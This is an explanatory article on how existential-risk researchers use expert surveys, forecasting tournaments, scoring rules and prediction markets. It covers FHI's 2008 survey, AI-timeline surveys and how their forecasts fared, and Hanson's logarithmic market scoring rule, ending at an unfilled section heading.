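# Forecasting and prediction markets in existential-risk research

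## Why researchers want probabilities for catastrophes, and how forecasts are graded

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could cause human extinction or wreck humanity's long-term prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, large asteroid impacts or artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Researchers want to know how likely these events are, but the record of past disasters helps only a little because the worst disasters have never happened. Since the mid-2000s, they have borrowed tools from weather forecasting, intelligence analysis and finance. They have questioned specialists under fixed procedures, run forecasting tournaments, and inferred probabilities from prices in markets where people bet on events.

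The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but a collapse from which humanity never recovered would also count. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could eventually recover. Researchers still disagree about the exact definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed rival definitions and asked, among other things, whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value.

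A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the literature has no single clear definition of the term. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold for each study, such as a billion deaths or the collapse of civilisation.

Four research groups recur in this work. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It closed on 16 April 2024, after the university faculty that housed it froze hiring and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was founded in 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* lists its founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett set up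 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, in 2011. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is newer and studies forecasting itself. Its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and it recruits panels of specialists and skilled amateurs to forecast AI progress, biological weapons and nuclear war.

### Why ask for a number

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that one of FHI's earliest discussions was about how to choose research topics with limited time and money. GiveWell, which advises donors, faced the same problem when it asked whether a philanthropist should fund work on one particular risk or on several at once, and whether anyone could produce more credible estimates of the risks.

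Probabilities help funders compare projects that address different risks. Suppose one danger has a 1-in-100 chance of ending civilisation this century and another has a 1-in-a-million chance. A project that removes one hundredth of the larger risk lowers the total risk by 1 in 10,000, while a project that removes half of the smaller risk lowers it by 1 in 2 million. Without the probabilities, a funder would probably choose the second project for its higher success rate and get 1/200 of the risk reduction. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argued in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that setting priorities requires some quantity to compare, as does trading one risk against another when a technology has both good and dangerous uses.

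Baum partly disagreed, arguing in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that a number is important only when it changes a decision. An action that lowers a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and officials often decide without any figures. This is right about actions with no downside, but research grants have one, since money spent on asteroids can't be spent on pandemics.

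Baum also objects that most of the studies Beard and his co-authors surveyed left out the probability that an event would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. That probability has to be multiplied by the probability that the event happens at all. If nuclear war had a 10% chance of occurring this century, and a 2% chance of ending civilisation if it occurred, the existential risk from it would be 0.2%. Quoting the 10% would overstate the risk by a factor of fifty.

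Researchers can calculate probabilities from historical data instead of asking people, but this has settled few questions. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the danger that laboratory work on influenza might start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment would then fail, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Of the sources Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI. Researchers therefore often have to use opinions, and their practical choice is how carefully to collect them.

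### Panels, tournaments and markets

Structured elicitation means collecting probability judgements by a fixed procedure, with set questions, rounds and a rule for combining the answers. The best-known version is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panel members answer the same questions separately. A facilitator then shares an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, anyone whose answer is far from the rest has to defend it, and everybody answers again. In the newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants argue with each other directly but submit their final estimates anonymously, without pressure to agree. The statistician Roger Cooke tested experts on questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who did well.

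The way experts are questioned can determine whether they give an estimate at all. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural epidemic that kills a billion people. Many rejected the premise. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, then what properties such a disease would need, and ended with usable estimates and a fair degree of agreement. One expert continued to reject the premise, arguing that public health services would always stop the disease in time. A sceptic might reply that Manheim had talked the others into accepting it. Deliberation has known faults of this sort. Panellists may adjust their answers to fit the group or become entrenched in opposing camps, and the organiser's choice of experts can determine much of the result in advance.

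A scored tournament relies less on credentials. Organisers ask many people for probabilities on questions that will soon have answers, then rank them by accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led, more than 2,000 people forecast world events. Some were consistently accurate across subjects and outperformed both specialists and professional intelligence analysts. The project called these generalists, who had a proven record on short-range questions, superforecasters. An hour of training in probability also improved forecasts noticeably. But the superforecasters' advantage shrank considerably on questions more than twelve months ahead, and existential-risk questions run for decades.

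Forecasters in a prediction market compete for money instead of a place in an organiser's ranking. They trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. As in a tournament, somebody must decide, under rules written in advance, whether the event occurred. Forecasters call this decision the resolution. FHI had links with both methods through Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, and Jason Matheny, who started forecasting tournaments.

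### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains on Saturday and sells for 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of rain is 40% buys, because the contract would pay 40 cents on average, while a trader who thinks the chance is 20% sells. The price moves until people want to buy as many contracts as others want to sell.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out where it stops. They assumed that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that an extra dollar is worth less to a person the richer that person is. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q*, facing a price π, then wants to hold

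*y* (*q* − π) / [π (1 − π)]

contracts, where a negative number means selling. With $100 each, the 40% trader wants to buy about 48 contracts at 30 cents and the 20% trader wants to sell about 48, so 30 cents clears the market. It is also the average of their beliefs, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz proved that this holds for any number of traders whose beliefs are unrelated to their wealth. Otherwise richer traders count for more. If the 40% trader had $300, the price would settle at 35 cents.

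The economist Charles Manski objected that a price need not equal traders' average belief. In his model, traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they have. At 33 cents, a buyer's dollar pays for about twice as many contracts as a seller's dollar can back, so the market balances only if there are twice as many sellers as buyers. One can then infer from the price only that two thirds of the traders put the chance below 33%, and the average belief could be 15% or 50%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered that this is an extreme case. With ordinary caution about risk, and beliefs spread over about ten percentage points, they found that price and average belief usually differ by less than one point.

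Their answer is weaker for catastrophes. The gap is widest for prices close to $0 or $1, and a contract on a rare disaster should trade near $0. They also assumed that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract, which is roughly true of rain on Saturday but not of a nuclear war. Some people might overpay for the contract as insurance, while others would pay little because they would not expect to be alive to collect.

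### Grading a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted one that forecasters could not game. As Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained, it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect one's score than to analyse the weather, and forecasters responded by "hedging". His remedy is now the standard measure. For *n* yes-or-no events it is

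Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster gets 0 and a perfectly wrong one gets 1. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2.)

The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

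logarithmic score = −(1/*n*) Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The minus sign makes lower scores better here too. Gneiting and Raftery wrote their scores as rewards, where higher is better, but most recent work treats them as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

Suppose it rains on Monday and stays dry on Tuesday and Wednesday. Ana knows only that it rains on one day in three at this time of year, so she forecasts a one-in-three chance of rain every day. Ben always forecasts no rain. Carla studies the charts.

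| Forecaster | Monday (rain) | Tuesday (dry) | Wednesday (dry) | Average error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | infinite |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The "average error" column shows the average distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring. It puts Ben ahead of Ana, although it looks like a sensible measure. If Ana's pay depended on it, she would do better to say zero than to give her honest forecast of one in three.

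Squaring the error removes that temptation. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *r*, the Brier score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She can't change the last term. The term before it is zero when she reports what she believes, and grows as her report moves away from her belief in either direction. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. They differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Ben's forecast of zero on Monday gets a penalty of 1 point before averaging under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. This difference matters a great deal when all the forecasts are close to zero.

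Ana's forecasts are also perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a one-in-three chance happen one time in three. A calibrated forecaster can still lack skill, as Ana does because she cannot tell wet days from dry ones the way Carla can. Gneiting and Raftery say forecasters should aim to be as definite as possible while staying calibrated.

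Three days of forecasts are far too few to establish any of this in practice, since Ana may just have been lucky. Brier examined 85 forecasts and found that when the forecaster gave a chance of rain of 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. A forecaster with this record can learn to adjust, and users can discount the forecasts in the meantime. The Weather Bureau's experimental forecasts covered six hours each, so this kind of evidence built up quickly.

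Forecasters earn trust through many resolved forecasts, but they can't build such a record on human extinction. Carl Sagan remarked that apocalyptic predictions cannot be tested by experiment, "at least not more than once". Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction, so the best score can only go to whoever gave a probability of zero. Forecasters can build a record on nearer and more common events instead, but Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to tell how success on short-range questions relates to success on long-range ones. When it launched, the Forecasting Research Institute listed improbable, distant and unobservable outcomes among the main gaps in the science of forecasting. It is therefore unclear how much of the trust that a forecaster, panel or market has earned on other questions should carry over to extinction.

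## The Oxford institute's surveys of experts, 2008 to 2016, and what became of their forecasts

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford and gave the participants a questionnaire. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked for each person's best guess at the chance of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. It was an informal poll, without the rounds and feedback of a structured elicitation. These were the median answers:

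| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
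| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

(Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom.)

The three columns separate the chance of a disaster from the chance that it kills everyone. Baum later found that most studies fail to make this distinction. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. For AI the two medians are equal, so the typical respondent apparently thought an AI capable of killing a billion people would kill everyone else too.

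Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also expected several biases, including the availability heuristic (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind) and unpacking bias (giving a danger a higher probability once it is split into named parts). They did not state how many people had answered.

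The estimates for individual causes fit the 19% total fairly well. If the eight causes were independent, their medians would combine to a 16.4% chance that at least one caused extinction. Counting nuclear wars only once, since they are also wars, gives 15.6%. Causes missing from the list would then have to add a risk of about 4% to reach 19%. Respondents did suggest some, including totalitarian world government, climate disasters and asteroid impacts. Oddly, the median risk of extinction was 5% for nanotech weapons but only 4% for all wars, although a war seems the most likely way for anyone to use such weapons on that scale.

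The medians for separate dangers need not add up to the median total, even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose three people each give 9% to a different danger and zero to the other two. The median for every danger is zero, but the median total is 9%. The fit in the 2008 figures is therefore weak evidence that individual respondents had consistent views.

Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, but it is unclear whether it counts towards the 60% forecast for a natural pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, and the questionnaire had no resolution rules for such a case. Even if it counted, one event would be weak evidence of the respondents' accuracy, and weaker still for their extinction forecasts.

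### How people quoted the 19%

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) gives the figure in a footnote, as the result of an informal poll whose respondents might not represent the wider expert community. Other writers were less careful. In July 2018, a Vox article by Liv Boeree gave a "5 to 19 percent chance of complete human extinction" this century.

That article came up in an online discussion, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, whose author had been telling people that the risk was about 10%, or 5–19%. He admitted that his best support was an informal survey from a 2008 conference. His other main source was the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, or 9.5% over a century. Simon Beard, who was then finishing his review of such estimates with Rowe and Fox, replied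 that Stern had needed a number for his discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. Beard thought Stern had picked the highest figure that would not sound alarmist, and that people then reused it as if it were an estimate. He added that commentators tend to drop the uncertainty range from any estimate and repeat a single figure. After cataloguing dozens of estimates, he felt it was "sometimes best not to put this kind of number on risks".

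The survey featured prominently in Aird's (2020) public spreadsheet of existential-risk estimates, where a column of subjective quality weights gave it 10, users of the forecasting site Metaculus 3, and most individual authors 1. The spreadsheet placed the survey's 19% next to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2120. The two estimates are not independent confirmation of each other, because Ord worked at FHI, and Aird warned that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked at length. They also cover different outcomes, since Ord included catastrophes that people survive. A scored tournament in 2022 produced much lower medians for extinction by 2100, about 6% from domain experts and 1% from superforecasters.

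### How good are surveys and markets as methods?

Beard, Rowe and Fox wanted researchers to be more selective about such numbers. They graded ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the available evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could use it) and utility for policy and communication. Seven of the ten are shown here.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
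|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by past accuracy | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian network | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

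A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. An adapted scientific model might be a climate or influenza model that researchers extend to extreme cases.

Beard and colleagues gave surveys and prediction markets the same grades. They praised the markets' general record but cited evidence that prices are biased when a market's closing date is far away. They also worried that traders with little information would trust a wrong price rather than correct it. They suggested markets on near misses instead, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit, perhaps with a philanthropist protecting traders' stakes against inflation. Despite the success of the superforecasters, they gave a low grade to weighting experts by past accuracy, because nobody can test an expert's accuracy on events without precedent.

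Baum replied, in his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, that the methods in the table that scored well on rigour, uncertainty and utility scored badly on accessibility, and that there are "no shortcuts to good risk analysis". He also thought that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off but argued that the field could easily improve on both sides of it. They seem to be right about the 2008 survey. Asking each respondent for a range as well as a best guess would have taken almost no extra effort, and they had noted that a few hours' training teaches most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably.

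The grades are the three authors' informal judgements, and none depends on whether a method's forecasts came true. For surveys of AI researchers, the forecasts can be checked against what happened.

### Asking AI researchers for dates

FHI's next large survey covered a single risk, artificial intelligence. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

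They also asked respondents to suppose that such a machine would exist some day, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", got 18% on average. But the average depended heavily on whom they had asked:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
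| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

The first two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise or host, and they supplied two thirds of the replies. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI. This matters a lot for the forecasts of catastrophe but less for the dates, since the most-cited authors' median for a 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than the overall figure. Müller and Bostrom also excluded anyone who answered "never" from their averages, as 28 people did for the 90% date.

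Earlier polls show how much the answers can depend on who is asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of those voting said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. By contrast, 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation.

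For the next survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, a team that included three people with posts at FHI, contacted every author from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015 instead of polling conference audiences. Of 1,634 people, 352 replied in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on it would not be especially likely to answer. The researchers also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations and country of origin.

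The 2016 survey's target was harder than Müller and Bostrom's because machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent supplied three points, such as the years by which the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2061, 45 years after the survey. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome for humanity, such as extinction, was 5%.

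That is the same 5% that participants at the 2008 conference gave for extinction by AI, although the questions differ and the 2016 respondents assumed that the machines would exist. Five per cent is also a convenient round number for people who think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

### How the 2016 forecasts did

Grace and her co-authors also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems, putting each to a random subset of at least 24 respondents. The answers gave FHI a list of dated forecasts that people could check within a few years, which the 2008 questionnaire had not provided.

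Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts in February 2023. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while the experts had expected about 9 by then. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better) and said the experts had done a fairly good job. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and moving all the forecasts earlier or later by half made the score worse.

A tougher benchmark is a forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which ones, and so gave every milestone a 28% chance. That forecaster would have scored 0.22. So the experts were about right on the overall pace of progress, but hardly better than this forecaster at picking which milestones would come first. Levermore's method was a little unfair to the experts, because he rounded their probabilities down to the nearest of 10%, 50% and 90%. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random,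 the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest.

The table below gives the median dates from the 2016 survey for eight of the milestones. The judgements marked "February 2023" are Levermore's.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
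| Beat the best human players at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | By February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026 |

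Some of these dates are debatable. Respondents were forecasting when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it tried. The Angry Birds milestone may have been feasible without any laboratory trying hard enough to reach it. The poker date refers to Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The evidence for the essay milestone is that OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade on a US history exam for high-school students, which includes essays, shortly after Levermore had marked the milestone as not reached.

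The experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America. The best human score that year was 90. The experts' median forecast for when AI would match the best human entrants was 25 years later than DeepSeek's report.

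The milestone for research mathematics required a machine to come up with publishable theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled a question about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). The date in the table is for that proof, about 33 years before the median forecast. A single result cannot show that machines do such work routinely, and the question came from Erdős rather than the model.

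Even respondents to a later survey did not expect this. In autumn 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked again about publishable theorems, and respondents gave a 50% chance by about 2045, 22 years later. For long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, they gave a 50% chance by about 2050, 27 years later.

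A check made in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2050 was too late, but not that it was too early, so these results don't establish that experts always expect AI too late. The experts had also allowed for fast progress in mathematics. Among those asked for dates, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of machines proving top theorems by 2026 and of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031. Still, good short-range results did not guarantee good long-range forecasts, even on the same subject. The same survey was about right on the number of milestones reached over six years but wrong by decades on two of its most distant ones.

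### What changes the answers

The 2016 researchers gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The two versions should agree, but they didn't. The first group's median forecast was a 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at everything within 40 years, while the second group's median probability for 40 years ahead was 30%. The gap was wider in the 2023 round, with forecasts of 17 years using fixed probabilities and 34 using fixed years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged them.

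Asking about jobs instead of tasks made even more difference. In 2016 the forecast was 45 years for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 122 years for machines that could do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Grace and her co-authors offered several possible explanations, including that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the question about occupations followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

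Wording also affects estimates of extinction. In 2023 different respondents saw different versions:

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the last row cannot be more probable than the one in the first, yet its median is twice as high. This resembles the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom had warned about, since naming a particular route to disaster may make it easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how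 the question was put, with much lower estimates when it included example odds of other rare events. A planner can't use these surveys to determine whether the risk is nearer 5% or 10%.

Forecasts also changed in response to events, but not for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in late 2019 and got a 50% date of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. The 2022 round of the Grace surveys also gave 2060, one year earlier than in 2016. Then ChatGPT appeared, and the 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, gave 2047. Between those two rounds, the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, while the median probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances stayed at 5%. Either the respondents thought that faster progress left the danger unchanged, or their answers about timing had little connection to their answers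 about risk.

### Expert dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing version of these surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched in June 2025. Every few weeks it puts new questions to the same AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who also give written reasons for their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median time spent on each of the first three surveys was 44 minutes, whereas the 2016 questionnaire took about 12. Repeating questions to the same people also lets researchers tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded.

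More careful procedures did not eliminate problems with wording. In one early question, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists to forecast what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each description as the best match. A panellist who answered 25% for rapid progress might have been certain that a quarter of the panel would pick it, or might have seen a one-in-four chance that everybody would. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its account of the results after readers pointed out the problem.

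The most recent dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's work. The survey asked experts to forecast the record on this measure at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result close to the median forecast, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

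For the long-range question, artificial general intelligence meant a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

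The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The chance of agreement this century is 80%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all this century, is 50%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. A straight line between the experts' 2050 and 2065 figures puts the overall 50% date at about 2057. In 2016, machine-learning researchers gave a date of 2061 for machines that also had to do physical work.

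## Market and tournament experiments by people linked to the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not reward respondents to its own surveys for accuracy, but two people linked to the institute worked on forecasting methods that include such rewards. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was a research associate at FHI until it closed. He has worked on prediction markets since 1988, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. Jason Matheny, who had worked at FHI, started forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, and Sandberg traces superforecasting to those tournaments.

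### Hanson's subsidised markets

An ordinary prediction market needs two people who disagree about a question at the same time. On an obscure question, they may never find each other. Even if they do, each may suspect that the other knows more. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) cites a theorem that, for this reason, perfectly rational traders who don't mind risk would never bet against each other.

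Hanson's solution was to have a sponsor who wants the forecast pay for it. The sponsor funds a program, called a market maker, that always offers to buy or sell at some price. The program can lose money to well-informed traders, which gives them a reason to take part. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) set out the pricing rule that became standard for such programs.

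Suppose traders can buy "yes" contracts, which pay $1 if an event happens, and "no" contracts, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Let *Y* and *N* be the numbers of each that traders hold. The program calculates a cost function

*C* = *b* ln[exp(*Y*/*b*) + exp(*N*/*b*)]

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. The price of a very small purchase of "yes" is the rate at which *C* rises with *Y*:

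price of yes = exp(*Y*/*b*) / [exp(*Y*/*b*) + exp(*N*/*b*)]

The two prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses *b*, and a larger *b* means that a purchase moves the price less.

If *b* = 250 and no contracts have been sold, both prices are 50 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is about 60% buys 100 yes contracts. This raises *C* from 250 ln 2 to 250 ln(*e*^0.4 + 1), so she pays $54.97, and the yes price rises to 59.87 cents. She stops there because the price now roughly matches her belief. She makes $45.03 if the event happens and loses $54.97 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain about $5.

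Her profit is the change in the forecast's logarithmic score, multiplied by *b*. A trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* gains *b* ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens, which here is 250 ln(0.5987/0.5), or $45.03. If it doesn't happen, her profit is *b* ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)], which is negative here. The rule therefore pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. Since the logarithmic score is proper, a risk-neutral trader who trades only once maximizes her expected profit by moving the price to the probability she believes. Chen and Pennock point out that someone who trades repeatedly might bluff, misleading others and then profiting from correcting their mistakes.

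The amount the sponsor owes depends only on the first and last prices. If one trader moves the price from 50 to 60 cents and another moves it to 80, she owes the same as if one person had made the whole move. She loses the most if traders push the price of the correct answer to $1, which costs her *b* ln 2, or $173.29. With *m* possible answers and equal starting prices, she can lose at most *b* ln *m*, however many people trade.

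The rule works less well for rare disasters. Suppose the sponsor opens a market at 1 cent and a trader has good evidence that the chance is 2%. With *b* at 250, he would gain only about $1 on average by moving the price to 2 cents, and few people would study the risk of nuclear war for that. Making *b* a thousand times larger would raise his expected gain to nearly $1,000, but the sponsor could owe $1.15 million if the disaster happened. The trader would also have to survive to collect his winnings. Hanson tried to get around this problem with "refuge tickets", which are tradable rights to a place in a shelter.

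### The Policy Analysis Market, DAGGRE and SciCast

Hanson was one of the main designers of the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, from 2001 to 2003. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military conditions in the Middle East. In July 2003 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a market for betting on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before any trading had begun, so there are no forecasts to score. Anyone who proposes a market on nuclear war or a deadly epidemic can expect the same objection.

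IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, funded Hanson's next two government markets, DAGGRE and SciCast, between 2010 and 2015. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013) reported in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 100 questions on foreign events open at a time and about 300 users a month, and it paid no bonus for accuracy. They planned about 1,000 questions and 3,000 monthly users for SciCast, which covered science and technology.

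Both were combinatorial markets, in which people can also bet on how events are related. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey and Twardy, 2012) gives the example of the Democrats winning both Ohio and Pennsylvania. Hanson proved that under his scoring rule, a bet on event A given event B leaves the probability of B unchanged, and that no other scoring rule guarantees this when there are three or more possible outcomes. A nuclear specialist could therefore bet on whether a border war would turn nuclear without affecting the market's estimate of whether the war would start. A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10^30 combinations of answers, too many to price individually, so the group used a Bayesian network to track the links between events.

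Laskey and Twardy acknowledged that it had been "surprisingly difficult" to beat an unweighted average of people's forecasts. DAGGRE's organisers reported that it beat the simple average IARPA used as a baseline, but another team easily won the tournament.

### Matheny's tournament and the superforecasters

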